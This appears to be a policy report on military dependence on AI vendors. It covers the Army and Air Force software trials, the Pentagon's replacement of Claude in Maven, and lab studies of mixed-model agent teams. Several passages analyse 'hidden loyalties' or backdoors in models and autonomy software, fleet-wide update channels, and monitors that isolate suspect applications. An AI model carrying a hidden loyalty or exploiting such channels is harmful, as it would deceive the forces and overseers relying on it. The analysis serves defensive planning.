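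Wasser and Wallin (2025), in *Build Allied AI or Risk Fighting Alone*, urged allies to settle the foundations of AI interoperability before each country builds its own arsenal. The experience with Link 16 supports their case on cost, because the partners had to fit one terminal to many aircraft already in service. But an early agreement could also lock in a bad design for decades. Allies would need to decide early which functions to connect as well as which formats to use.

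NATO has a useful model in STANAG 4586, its standard for controlling drones, which divides access into five levels. At the first level, another force can receive a drone's pictures through its owner, and at the second it can receive them directly. At the third it can steer the camera or other payload, at the fourth it can fly the drone, and at the fifth it can also launch and land it. An owner can therefore let an ally watch through its drone without letting the ally fly it. But the levels describe what a connection makes possible, and the owner still has to configure the drone to block access beyond the level it allows.

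An order sent over Link 16 reaches a pilot who knows their own government's caveats and can reply that they cannot comply. A drone has no one on board to do this. To make its caveats bind a drone under an allied orchestrator, a government would have to write them into the drone's software as limits on places, targets and times, and keep the key needed to change them. It would also need its own engineers to check that the drone obeyed, or else rely on the vendor's word. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* notes that NATO's poorer members have put their defence money into modernising conventional forces, so the states with the fewest such engineers would depend most on someone else's software to enforce their limits.

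## Field trials of competing command software and interchangeable autonomy

From September 2025 to June 2026, two US Army divisions tried rival companies' versions of the Army's new command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Over much the same period, the Air Force flew rival companies' software on the same uncrewed aircraft. These trials come closer than audits or alliance agreements to showing whether a military can keep several AI vendors and still fight as a single force. The Army ended up with many companies' applications running on one company's data layer. The Air Force kept ownership of the interface between aircraft and software, so it can still change suppliers, but it plans to pick a main supplier in 2027.

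### Two prototypes in two divisions

In July 2025 the Army awarded a team under Anduril $99.6 million over 11 months to prototype Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) at the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards ‘Team Anduril’ nearly $100M to lead NGC2 prototype* (2025). The team worked on all four layers of the system, from radios to applications. In September a team under Lockheed Martin received $26 million, for up to 16 months, to build only a data layer for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. That division kept its radios and servers from C2 Fix, a stopgap that relied mostly on commercial equipment. More than 80 vendors had offered to lead a team or supply a part. The Army's Joseph Welch said the competition was just beginning, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control*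 (2025).

Officials told GAO that using several vendors encourages innovation and lets the Army revisit its choices. They also wanted to learn how heavy and light units would use the system differently. They did not cite protection against a disloyal vendor, so the program's goals did not require the Army to keep two data layers once it had learned what it wanted to know.

The trials were also a poor comparison of the competing software. Anduril's team had almost four times as much money and new hardware as well as software, and it worked with a heavier division in different terrain. If one division had processed targets faster, nobody could have told whether the software, the radios or the soldiers were the reason.

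### From Ivy Sting to Fort Irwin

The 4th Infantry Division tested its prototype in a series of events called Ivy Sting, planned for every month from August 2025 to March 2026. In Washington Technology, Zach Kramer, who leads Anduril's work on the system, compared the events to software sprints in which the team would plan, develop for three weeks, put the result in the field and use the soldiers' feedback for the next round. At a live-fire exercise, crews fired 26 missions with howitzers. Anduril, which sells the software, reported that it let them fire in seconds while crews on the old system struggled with delays.

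The Army's own results were more mixed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the division met 11 of 13 critical objectives in the third Ivy Sting, and that some software was not ready, though it was not due until January. The Army's test command studied an event in early 2026 and found that the applications had improved and that data passed between joint and multinational partners, but that the event had not pushed the communications equipment to capacity. In May the division ran over 160 field computers, 2,500 devices and 40 applications across two training areas in Colorado, under simulated cyber and electronic attack.

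Lockheed's version was tested in a separate series of exercises, Lightning Surge. The third of six planned exercises, also in May, connected sensors, artillery and airspace management across Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines. Lockheed's team had to work over longer distances than Anduril's, which had to connect more equipment at one time.

In July 2026 the 4th Infantry Division took its prototype to Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert, for a mock battle against an opposing force. The wider event lasted ten days and involved some 10,000 participants and 90 technologies, according to Terrill, a contributor to Military Times. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the system "functional but not optimized". Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of it because of connection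 problems, and that others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. The hardware performed so badly in the heat that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, adds that soldiers were also handling new drones that were not connected to NGC2 at the time.

Heat and lost signals would affect a single vendor's system just as much, so most of these faults are weak evidence of the difficulty of combining several vendors' systems. The unconnected drones are better evidence. Even after ten months of work on one data layer, with the vendors' engineers on hand, soldiers received new equipment faster than anyone connected it.

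### What the layers cost

The Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2026, which GAO divided by layer:

| Layer | Request, $ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Transport (radios, satellite links) | 1,742 | 52.7% |
| Infrastructure (servers, cloud) | 1,211 | 36.6% |
| Application | 215 | 6.5% |
| Data | 140 | 4.2% |
| Total | 3,308 | 100% |

If the Army wanted to save money, the data layer was an odd place to start. It was the cheapest of the four, and a single company or intruder could use it to falsify every unit's picture of the battle. Lockheed's $26 million agreement equalled less than 1 per cent of that year's request, although a second data layer in daily use would cost far more than a prototype because the Army would have to host, secure and support it in every unit that ran it.

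Officials put the price of the full system for the 4th Infantry Division at over $1 billion, including hardware, software and licences. At that price, the 11 divisions the Army wants to equip by the end of fiscal 2032 would cost more than $11 billion, excluding the four corps headquarters and upkeep, though lighter divisions should cost less. Officials expected to spend at least several billion dollars a year, but said they needed lessons from the trials before they could estimate the system's lifetime cost. The Army accepted GAO's recommendation to produce that estimate. Until it does, there is no baseline for calculating how much a second data layer would add to the cost.

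The Army has sought funding without waiting for the estimate. It requested $4 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Axios. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that Congress had considered withholding half of the program's development funds until it had proof that the system worked.

### The security memo and the Army's answer

In a memo dated September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli found that any authorised user of Anduril's version of NGC2 could open every application without being logged. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," he wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg. The prototype also hosted other companies' applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. Chiulli judged that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access. He described a "rush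 to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told Reuters in October 2025 that engineers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Controlling access to each piece of data was taking longer. Later that month, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's communications chief, still described labelling data and granting access by a user's attributes as a goal, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*.

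By August 2026, officials described a stricter process. Every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers used it, and the Army excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. These accounts come from the people responsible for the system. If they are accurate, a shared platform can contain a malicious application better than separate systems could, because one monitor covers every application. Whoever runs that monitor could also use it to cut off a properly working application during a battle.

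Security approval also gives vendors a reason to use the same platform. Garciga expected the Palantir cloud service that the prototype runs on to receive a continuous authority to operate, a standing approval that would let the Army release updates faster. Approval for other Army software may take three to six months. An application that can run on the approved service probably reaches soldiers sooner than an equally good one that cannot, and so do its updates.

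Soldiers also pushed for an easier login, because an early version of the tablet software made them repeatedly type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with further checks in the background. The request was understandable, but a single login also means that one stolen identity may give access to more systems.

### One data layer, many applications

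On June 22, 2026, five weeks before the Fort Irwin test ended, the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) cites ten months of feedback and data from both divisions' exercises, but gives no scores and does not compare the two versions. Army and company officials had described the two teams' work as complementary, although Lawrence writes that Anduril beat Lockheed.

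Speed is the best-supported explanation for the Army's choice of Anduril. The Army planned to equip all its divisions within five years, and in May Dan Driscoll, then Army secretary, told senators that two or three would be better. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that the Army made the award under an existing ten-year agreement with Anduril, worth up to $20 billion, so it didn't need a separate contract. Anduril had also tested its data layer together with new hardware, while Lockheed had tested its own on the stopgap equipment. These advantages made Anduril the quicker choice but don't show that its software was better.

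Lockheed, which still tailors applications and hardware for the 25th Infantry Division, is helping to replace its own team's data layer with Anduril's. Anduril told DefenseScoop in June that it had started the replacement and hoped to finish by the end of the year. This suggests that changing a data layer takes about six months for one division when the outgoing vendor cooperates and the layer has been in use for less than ten months. Replacing one after ten years, across 11 divisions and against the incumbent's wishes, would take much longer.

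On September 30 the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with $162.8 million to extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands Army forces in the Pacific. In October it announced $93.6 million for nine companies to build applications over one year, or about $10 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The nine range from General Dynamics Mission Systems to smaller firms such as Onebrief and Rune Technologies, and all their applications will run on the software that Anduril, Palantir, Raft and Striveworks built with the Army. Those four are partners in one product, so they do not check one another as rivals would.

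Lawrence reported that Anduril said, when announcing its contract, that one company should not control every part of the Army's command system. More than 60 companies contribute to NGC2, and none controls all of it. Welch has told vendors that they will do well as long as their products keep delivering value. The Army can drop an application without disturbing the rest, but it cannot do the same with the data layer, which the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) calls "the heart of NGC2". Even where two companies' applications do the same job for different units, both applications read the same data.

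The case for a common layer is still strong. If each of 40 applications were updated once a month, engineers would have to run 480 adapter tests a year on one data layer, or 960 if every application had to work on two, even if neither layer ever changed. The Army could have avoided some of this testing by owning a detailed interface and requiring both data layers to follow it, so that a company could write an application once and run it on either. Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor, who manages the program, says the Army is giving industry "a blueprint and reference point" for integration. But Military Times describes Lattice, the Anduril software at the centre of the system, as proprietary, and the Army's June announcement includes nothing on who owns the interfaces.

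### Rival software on the same aircraft

The Air Force insisted on owning the interface for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. It buys the aircraft separately from their mission autonomy, the software that works out how to carry out a task such as patrolling an area or engaging a target. Different software handles the safety-critical task of flying, and engineers don't have to change it when they update the mission autonomy.

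The interface is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). A consortium that includes the Air Force developed it, along with a kit that companies use to write compatible software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The aircraft makers integrate the software with the airframes. The Air Force aims to prevent vendor lock, according to its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*.

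In February 2026 General Atomics reported that its drone had flown for more than four hours under software from Collins Aerospace, while a person on the ground sent it commands. By then Anduril had spent several months fitting Shield AI's program, Hivemind, to its own drone but had not yet flown the two together, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). Anduril's drone later flew under Hivemind and switched to Anduril's own program mid-flight. The Collins and Shield AI programs have each flown on both the General Atomics and Anduril drones. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a project page that collects these results, says software can move between aircraft "in hours rather than months".

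Fitting a new program to an aircraft for the first time took months, even with a common interface, but switching between programs that engineers had already fitted took less than one flight. Neither the Air Force nor the companies have given a dollar cost for either step.

| | Army data layer | Air Force mission autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Runs through Anduril's proprietary software; the Army provides a blueprint for joining | Government-owned |
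| Time to change supplier | About six months planned for one division | Several months for a first fitting, then possible within a flight |
| What the trials tested | A whole division in a mock battle | Individual aircraft under one program at a time |
| Suppliers afterwards | One data layer, more than 60 companies in the wider system | Two aircraft makers and three competing software companies, with one main software supplier from 2027 |

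The Air Force had an easier problem than the Army. An autonomy program exchanges a limited set of commands and sensor readings with one aircraft, while a data layer has to represent the meaning of all the terms that artillery, logistics and intelligence staff use. The flights also did not test the hardest part of interoperability, whether drones running different companies' software can fight in one formation without interfering with each other. The Army's trials at least used many companies' products in the same battle.

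### How long the Air Force will keep several suppliers

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered production aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril, at least 150 of them by the end of the decade, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. It also set up a six-year pool of six companies for the software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). Anduril, Collins and Shield AI will compete in two six-month phases. The Air Force will then select a "primary" provider for this first batch of aircraft, according to Defence Industry Europe. The news site SOFX reports that the choice is due in summer 2027.

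The other companies will not necessarily drop out, because the Air Force can buy a software licence from any of the six during the contract, according to GovCon Wire. But somebody has to keep their programs ready. Six programs and two kinds of aircraft make 12 pairings, and testers cannot predict from a common interface how each program will behave on each aircraft. Testing only the main supplier's program covers two pairings. Keeping one alternative ready means testing four, and repeating the tests as the software changes. A budget office looking for savings might cut the tests of the alternative because it is not in use.

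A main supplier whose software flies all 150 aircraft could put a hidden loyalty in every one, whichever company built them. Three suppliers with equal shares could each do so in 50. An aircraft maker could also insert a hidden loyalty, because it supplies the parts that carry out the autonomy software's commands. If the two makers split the order evenly, each could affect 75 aircraft. Anduril is the only company with contracts for both aircraft and autonomy software, so if it wins the software competition, its software will fly all 150 aircraft and it will have built about half of them.

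Because the Air Force owns the interface, if investigators found a backdoor in one company's program, technicians could load another company's program without redesigning the aircraft. The Army could not replace its data layer nearly as fast. The Air Force would need to have licensed and tested the second program beforehand, and investigators would need to find the backdoor before anyone used it.

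Quick replacement also creates a new danger. Open Arsenal lists as an advantage of the architecture that the Air Force can send new behaviours to "the entire unmanned fleet simultaneously". Whoever controls that update channel could change every aircraft at once, including those with a rival's software. The Air Force could make each squadron approve and install its own updates, but aircraft from two squadrons might then have to fly together with different versions until the slower squadron caught up.

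## Maven and the replacement of Claude: evidence from systems in use

The Army and Air Force trials followed a schedule, with the vendors' engineers close by to fix faults. The Maven Smart System, by contrast, has been in daily use for years. In 2026 the Pentagon removed Maven's language model, Anthropic's Claude, while officers were relying on it in the war against Iran. Nobody has published the costs, but this is probably the clearest public case of an armed force changing an AI supplier in a working command system.

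### How one system replaced several

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to bring AI to American troops. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon became the main contractor. According to CSIS, before Maven's software existed, analysts sometimes had to collect printouts from terminals in different places. Many sensor makers had used their own data formats.

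Maven works as a hub for these feeds. Linking each of eight older systems to all 179 sources that Central Command connected in 2024 would have required 1,432 connections, compared with 179 for Maven alone. The actual reduction is smaller because each older system needed only some of the feeds. Other vendors can also contribute, as long as their products connect to Palantir's platform. In two examples that Palantir published in March 2026, Maven took in detections from an outside AI system and from drone sensors, and its assistants then analysed them.

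Palantir won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later, Maven had more than 20,000 users, and the ceiling on Palantir's contract for it had passed $1 billion. Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS extrapolated from that rate to about 80,000 users in 2026, so the true number could be quite different. Every combatant command now uses the system.

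On March 9, 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. He wrote that the change would give Maven stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, the targeting system at Indo-Pacific Command. Feinberg also moved Maven to the chief digital and AI office and asked for options to place it permanently under a new CJADC2 office.

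The services have begun to build their routines around Maven. The Marine Corps has made a new app for situation reports mandatory, and it will run inside Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *maven smart system* page. The Army is adding Maven to its schools, including an eight-hour course for operators. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* quotes Mike Clowser, the head of the training plan, as saying that the software was reaching units so fast that instructors had to hurry. Maven automates work that soldiers used to do in older command-post software.

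In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reported that his office is now adding logistics, readiness, supply-chain and budget data, partly because the Iran war showed that planners needed a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. Stanley prefers to license such software from companies instead of owning it.

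He gave only a rough count of the replaced systems and did not name them. Retiring them spared staff a great deal of copying, but it also removed a fallback if Maven failed or somebody corrupted it. Although the Pentagon never meant the older systems as a safeguard, an intruder trying to deceive a headquarters would have had to falsify several of them consistently. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) cites critics who worry about long-term dependence on one contractor and about placing so much military data on one platform.

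A buyer can partly limit that dependence. Poland has agreed to pay about $300 million over five years to use Maven throughout its armed forces. Poland's defence minister said that the Polish military alone would hold the keys, servers and data, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. NATO has also bought its own version. Separate servers and keys make it hard for an administrator in one country to read or change another's data, but a flaw in Palantir's software could still affect every customer.

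### What users gained

Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's first director, said analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, software that halved the time spent collecting would leave about 17 times as much time for analysis. This makes the results of the 18th Airborne Corps' small targeting cell easier to believe.

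Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer vision detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. An unnamed official at the same agency credited the models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Stanley said that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now receive them in minutes, with possible targets already marked.

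Maven also speeds up the release of intelligence to allies, which GAO's auditors found to be one of the hardest problems to fix. One feature tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and sends releasable products to partners' networks, using a language model to search the policies.

These gains came from both connecting the data and applying AI to it, and nobody has separated the two effects. Most of the estimates come from people who built or ran the system. The estimates also compare Maven with the disconnected systems it replaced. A ministry choosing between one vendor and several would need to compare Maven with two or three rival products that all read the same feeds, and no one has tried that at this scale.

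### The dispute over Claude

Maven gets its language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, whose commercial version offers models from several companies. On the Pentagon's classified networks, however, Maven had only Claude, because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to place its models there. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor. The platform could accept many models, but each needed a great deal of work before it could run on those networks.

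In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude's use for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI's surveillance powers in mind. The Pentagon argued that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that lives could depend on a model whose maker might restrict or alter it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these positions in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

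On February 27, 2026, Secretary Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using its products. The formal designation followed on March 3 under two statutes. Anthropic challenged both in court, with opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the first designation, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage.

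On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read FASCSA as requiring a reasonable finding of risk but no hostile motive. The majority found the Pentagon's concern reasonable, citing evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The Pentagon can keep excluding Claude in the meantime.

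### Seven months of replacement

| Date in 2026 | Days after designation | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | 0 | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a risk |
| March 5 | 2 | The chief information officer orders removal from all systems within 180 days |
| March 17 | 14 | Stanley expects to need more than a month to start the change |
| June 8 | 97 | Tests of replacement models for classified systems continue |
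| September 10 | 191 | Michael puts the change at about 90 per cent |
| October 5 | 216 | The Pentagon says that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

According to a Reuters report that Air Force Times carried in March, Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven to replace Claude because developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to create a number of the system's prompts and workflows. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, staff stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some went back to searching datasets by hand with tools such as Excel.

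Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. Stanley gave a similar estimate in September, saying that the whole path from announcing a requirement to approving a product for military networks could take 18 months. His staff were already working on alternatives in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the candidates to replace Claude were from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

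The seven months reflect reluctance to switch as well as technical difficulty. One contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Some Pentagon staff delayed on purpose because they were still building workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement.

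Nobody has published a total cost. The Pentagon told contractors to report where they relied on Anthropic's products and to begin winding them down, and trade associations told the California court that some members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Lost working time is easy to underestimate because small delays add up across a system as large as Maven. If one in ten of its estimated 80,000 users had lost an hour a week for 31 weeks, the total would be 248,000 hours, or about 124 working years. The one in ten and the hour are invented for illustration.

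The evidence on whether the replacements are worse is thin and mixed. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Another US official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections, since GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, could not reach an inbox or let users build agents. If that is right, the loss came mostly from poor integration and would have affected any vendor's model.

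### When Maven changed models

Officials and the BBC's sources disagree about when Claude left Maven. On September 10 Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Stanley had said in mid-March that starting the move would take more than a month, so by the officials' account Maven changed models between late April and July, roughly two to four months after the designation. Michael did not say whether his 90 per cent figure for the whole department counted systems, users or requests.

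In early October, several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran. Sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven. The Pentagon said on October 5 that it had stopped using Claude, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's republication of the BBC article.

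Both accounts could be true. The BBC's article does not specifically tie the use in that last week to Maven. Its sources describe analysts organising images in Maven and then feeding the data into Claude and other models, which might have continued after Palantir changed the model inside its own software. Alternatively, the change inside Maven may have been incomplete. Michael had an interest in presenting it as finished, most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and no public record settles the question.

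The Pentagon gave MeriTalk the same statement for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, that it had stopped using the products. Michael was less categorical on November 20, when CNBC asked him whether the department used Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he answered "Not for sort of war activities" and added supply chain work and whatever else Anthropic refused to do. Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software weaknesses, might explain the narrower answer. In May, Michael had described it as a separate matter that the whole government was handling.

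### Why it took months and not years

The Pentagon replaced Claude faster than Saunders expected, but it had advantages that another buyer might lack. Senior leaders gave the order, and one official said that staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". OpenAI, Google and xAI all had capable models and were willing to supply classified networks. Palantir could keep its contract by doing the rebuilding. Maven's map, data feeds and permissions could stay as they were, so most officers could keep using software they knew.

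The way the Pentagon ran Claude also helped. Anthropic delivered the model to the department or a main contractor and then had no access to it. According to evidence the government did not rebut in California, the company could not see the military's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. An update required a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon tested before anyone used it. Claude therefore kept working during the war while Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in court. A vendor that ran the model on its own servers could have cut off the service in a day, months before a replacement was ready. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also repeatedly offered to help with the transition, which a hostile supplier would not do.

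The Army also planned to change its data layer within months, and the Air Force first installed new autonomy software within months. In all three cases, the buyer replaced one part of a larger system and the other suppliers cooperated.

Replacing Maven would be much harder than replacing Claude. Engineers would have to reconnect its feeds and recreate programs such as the Marine Corps' reporting app. If 80,000 users each needed an eight-hour course, the training alone would take 640,000 hours, or about 320 working years. Each system that Maven absorbs adds to that total.

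If investigators found a hidden loyalty in a model, even a few months would be too long to wait for a replacement. Commanders would have to switch the model off immediately, and their staff would have to do its work in Excel unless engineers had already fitted and tested a second model.

Replacing Claude also left the risk of a hidden loyalty in place. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court in Washington found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models and can update them. The Pentagon's case distinguished Anthropic by its record with the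 government and its refusal of the contract terms, but neither is evidence of whether somebody has tampered with a rival's model.

### Several models on one platform

The Pentagon now wants several models available, and Michael promised that the department would never again depend on one. He said in September that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the leading company changes every month or even every week. He also thinks that different models suit different missions.

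This is redundancy, which means having a spare when one product fails, falls behind or becomes unavailable. An armed force can have redundancy without separation. Suppose each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming unusable in a given year. The chance of having no working model is 10 per cent with one model and 0.1 per cent with three. But if an intruder also has a 10 per cent chance of taking control of the platform that serves the models, that chance remains 10 per cent however many models the platform offers.

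Replacing Claude with ChatGPT does not reduce the power of whoever controls the platform. In the terms of the three-fleet example, the platform is still a minimal cut set with one member. The Army's divisions are getting a different data layer, led by Anduril, but Palantir is a partner in that too.

Adding models can increase the chance that at least one contains something its developer has hidden. If each of three developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of having hidden something in its model, the chance that at least one has done so is 27.1 per cent. A bad model would affect only the questions that officers put to it, so it would do less harm than if it answered everything. But a plotter may need to mislead only one headquarters on one day, and if officers choose whichever model suits the mission, they might consult any of the three.

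The Pentagon could get some protection against hidden loyalties by using the same models differently. It could assign different models to different commands, so that no single developer influenced them all. It could also put the most important questions to two models and have an analyst examine any disagreement. That would double the computing for those questions and take up scarce analyst time, which Maven was meant to save. Michael's remarks suggest that models would be chosen by mission, and he mentioned no such cross-check.

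Stronger separation would require a second platform with its own administrators, serving some of the combatant commands. If both platforms read the same 179 sources, Central Command's figure for 2024, they would need 358 adapters instead of 179, plus a second set of security approvals. Training would increase less, because few officers would need to learn both platforms. Nobody has published a price for a second platform. The Pentagon has been consolidating instead, with a new program of record that has already replaced several systems and is taking on more of their work.

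### When a supplier refuses

Maven's history gives little support to one argument for using several vendors, that each extra firm is one more that might refuse an improper request. A government with more suppliers loses less when one of them refuses. Google withdrew in 2018, and the project continued with Palantir. Anthropic refused two kinds of use in 2026, and the Pentagon replaced its model in about seven months. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns.

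The government can also threaten to compel a supplier. At the same meeting, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the two restrictions. He did not carry out the threat, but a leader trying to seize power might carry out a similar one.

The restrictions on Claude's use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the military used Claude, so they would have done little to restrain an official who neither respected contracts nor feared a lawsuit. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract. The models that replaced Claude therefore come from companies willing to accept those terms, and adding a second or third such company puts no new limit on what a commander may ask.

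Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public. Its lawsuit put the Pentagon's internal risk memo and months of negotiating emails before a judge, and the public would probably have seen none of this if every supplier had agreed. Easy replacement also has a benefit, because a company that tried to extort concessions by withholding its model would soon lose its leverage if a rival's model was ready.

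A refusal would be harder to get around if several companies made it together. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both companies, however, signed agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

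## Laboratory experiments with AI models from different developers

When the Pentagon replaced Claude, the platform's data, its users' habits and the war itself were also changing, so nobody can isolate the effect of changing developers. Laboratory researchers can hold the task fixed and change only the model. They have measured how well different models work together and how often models from different developers make the same mistakes. Their tasks are mostly mazes, games, exam questions and programming problems, which are very different from the work of a headquarters at war. The results are therefore better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it would be in military command.

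### Mixed teams

Teams of AI agents often fail even when all their models come from one developer. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* attributes 32.3 per cent of failures to misalignment between agents, using MAST, a classification scheme that Berkeley researchers published in 2025. For example, an agent went ahead without asking about an ambiguity (6.8 per cent) or ignored what another agent had told it (1.9 per cent). None of the scheme's categories concerns differences between developers' models, so a buyer with a single vendor should expect these failures too.

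Tim Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, compared pairs of agents running on the same model (matched pairs) with pairs running on different models (mixed pairs). Two agents had to find a route through a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each saw a copy with about half the squares hidden, and both had to agree on every move. The researchers tested 32 models alone and with a copy of themselves, and ran selected mixed pairs at least 50 times each. Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. The odds of a conflict were 0.60 times as high in matched pairs as in mixed pairs. If half of the mixed-pair runs had a conflict, for example, about 38 per cent of the matched-pair runs would.

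In one failed run, an agent gave positions as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row. Both agents were copies of Grok 3, so buying from one developer would not have prevented the error. A fixed coordinate format would have prevented it, and armed forces already use a standard map grid and message fields with agreed meanings. The maze results probably overstate how much mixing models from different developers hurts performance where such standards apply.

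Acting together at the right moment is harder to standardise. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, used a survival game in which three agents gather materials, build and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act in the same turn, or one to quickly finish what another has started. The researchers compared each of six mixed teams with the average score of its three models when each played with copies of itself. Five of the mixed teams played 10 games each and the sixth played 20. All six scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, while the score for basic tasks was 1.1 points higher.

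These losses are large relative to the scores. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two smaller Gemma models had a baseline of 11.9 per cent on coordination. It scored 5.0 per cent with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 per cent after the agents exchanged roles, losses of 58 and 28 per cent. Google makes all three models. The three teams that combined models from two or three companies lost between 2.2 and 3.0 points, while the Google-only teams lost 1.3, 3.3 and 6.9. In this small sample, mixing models lowered scores, and mixing companies had no visible additional effect. A single vendor that uses a large model for planning and small ones on its drones might therefore see similar losses. Tessera and colleagues call their mixed-team results initial evidence because they come from one game.

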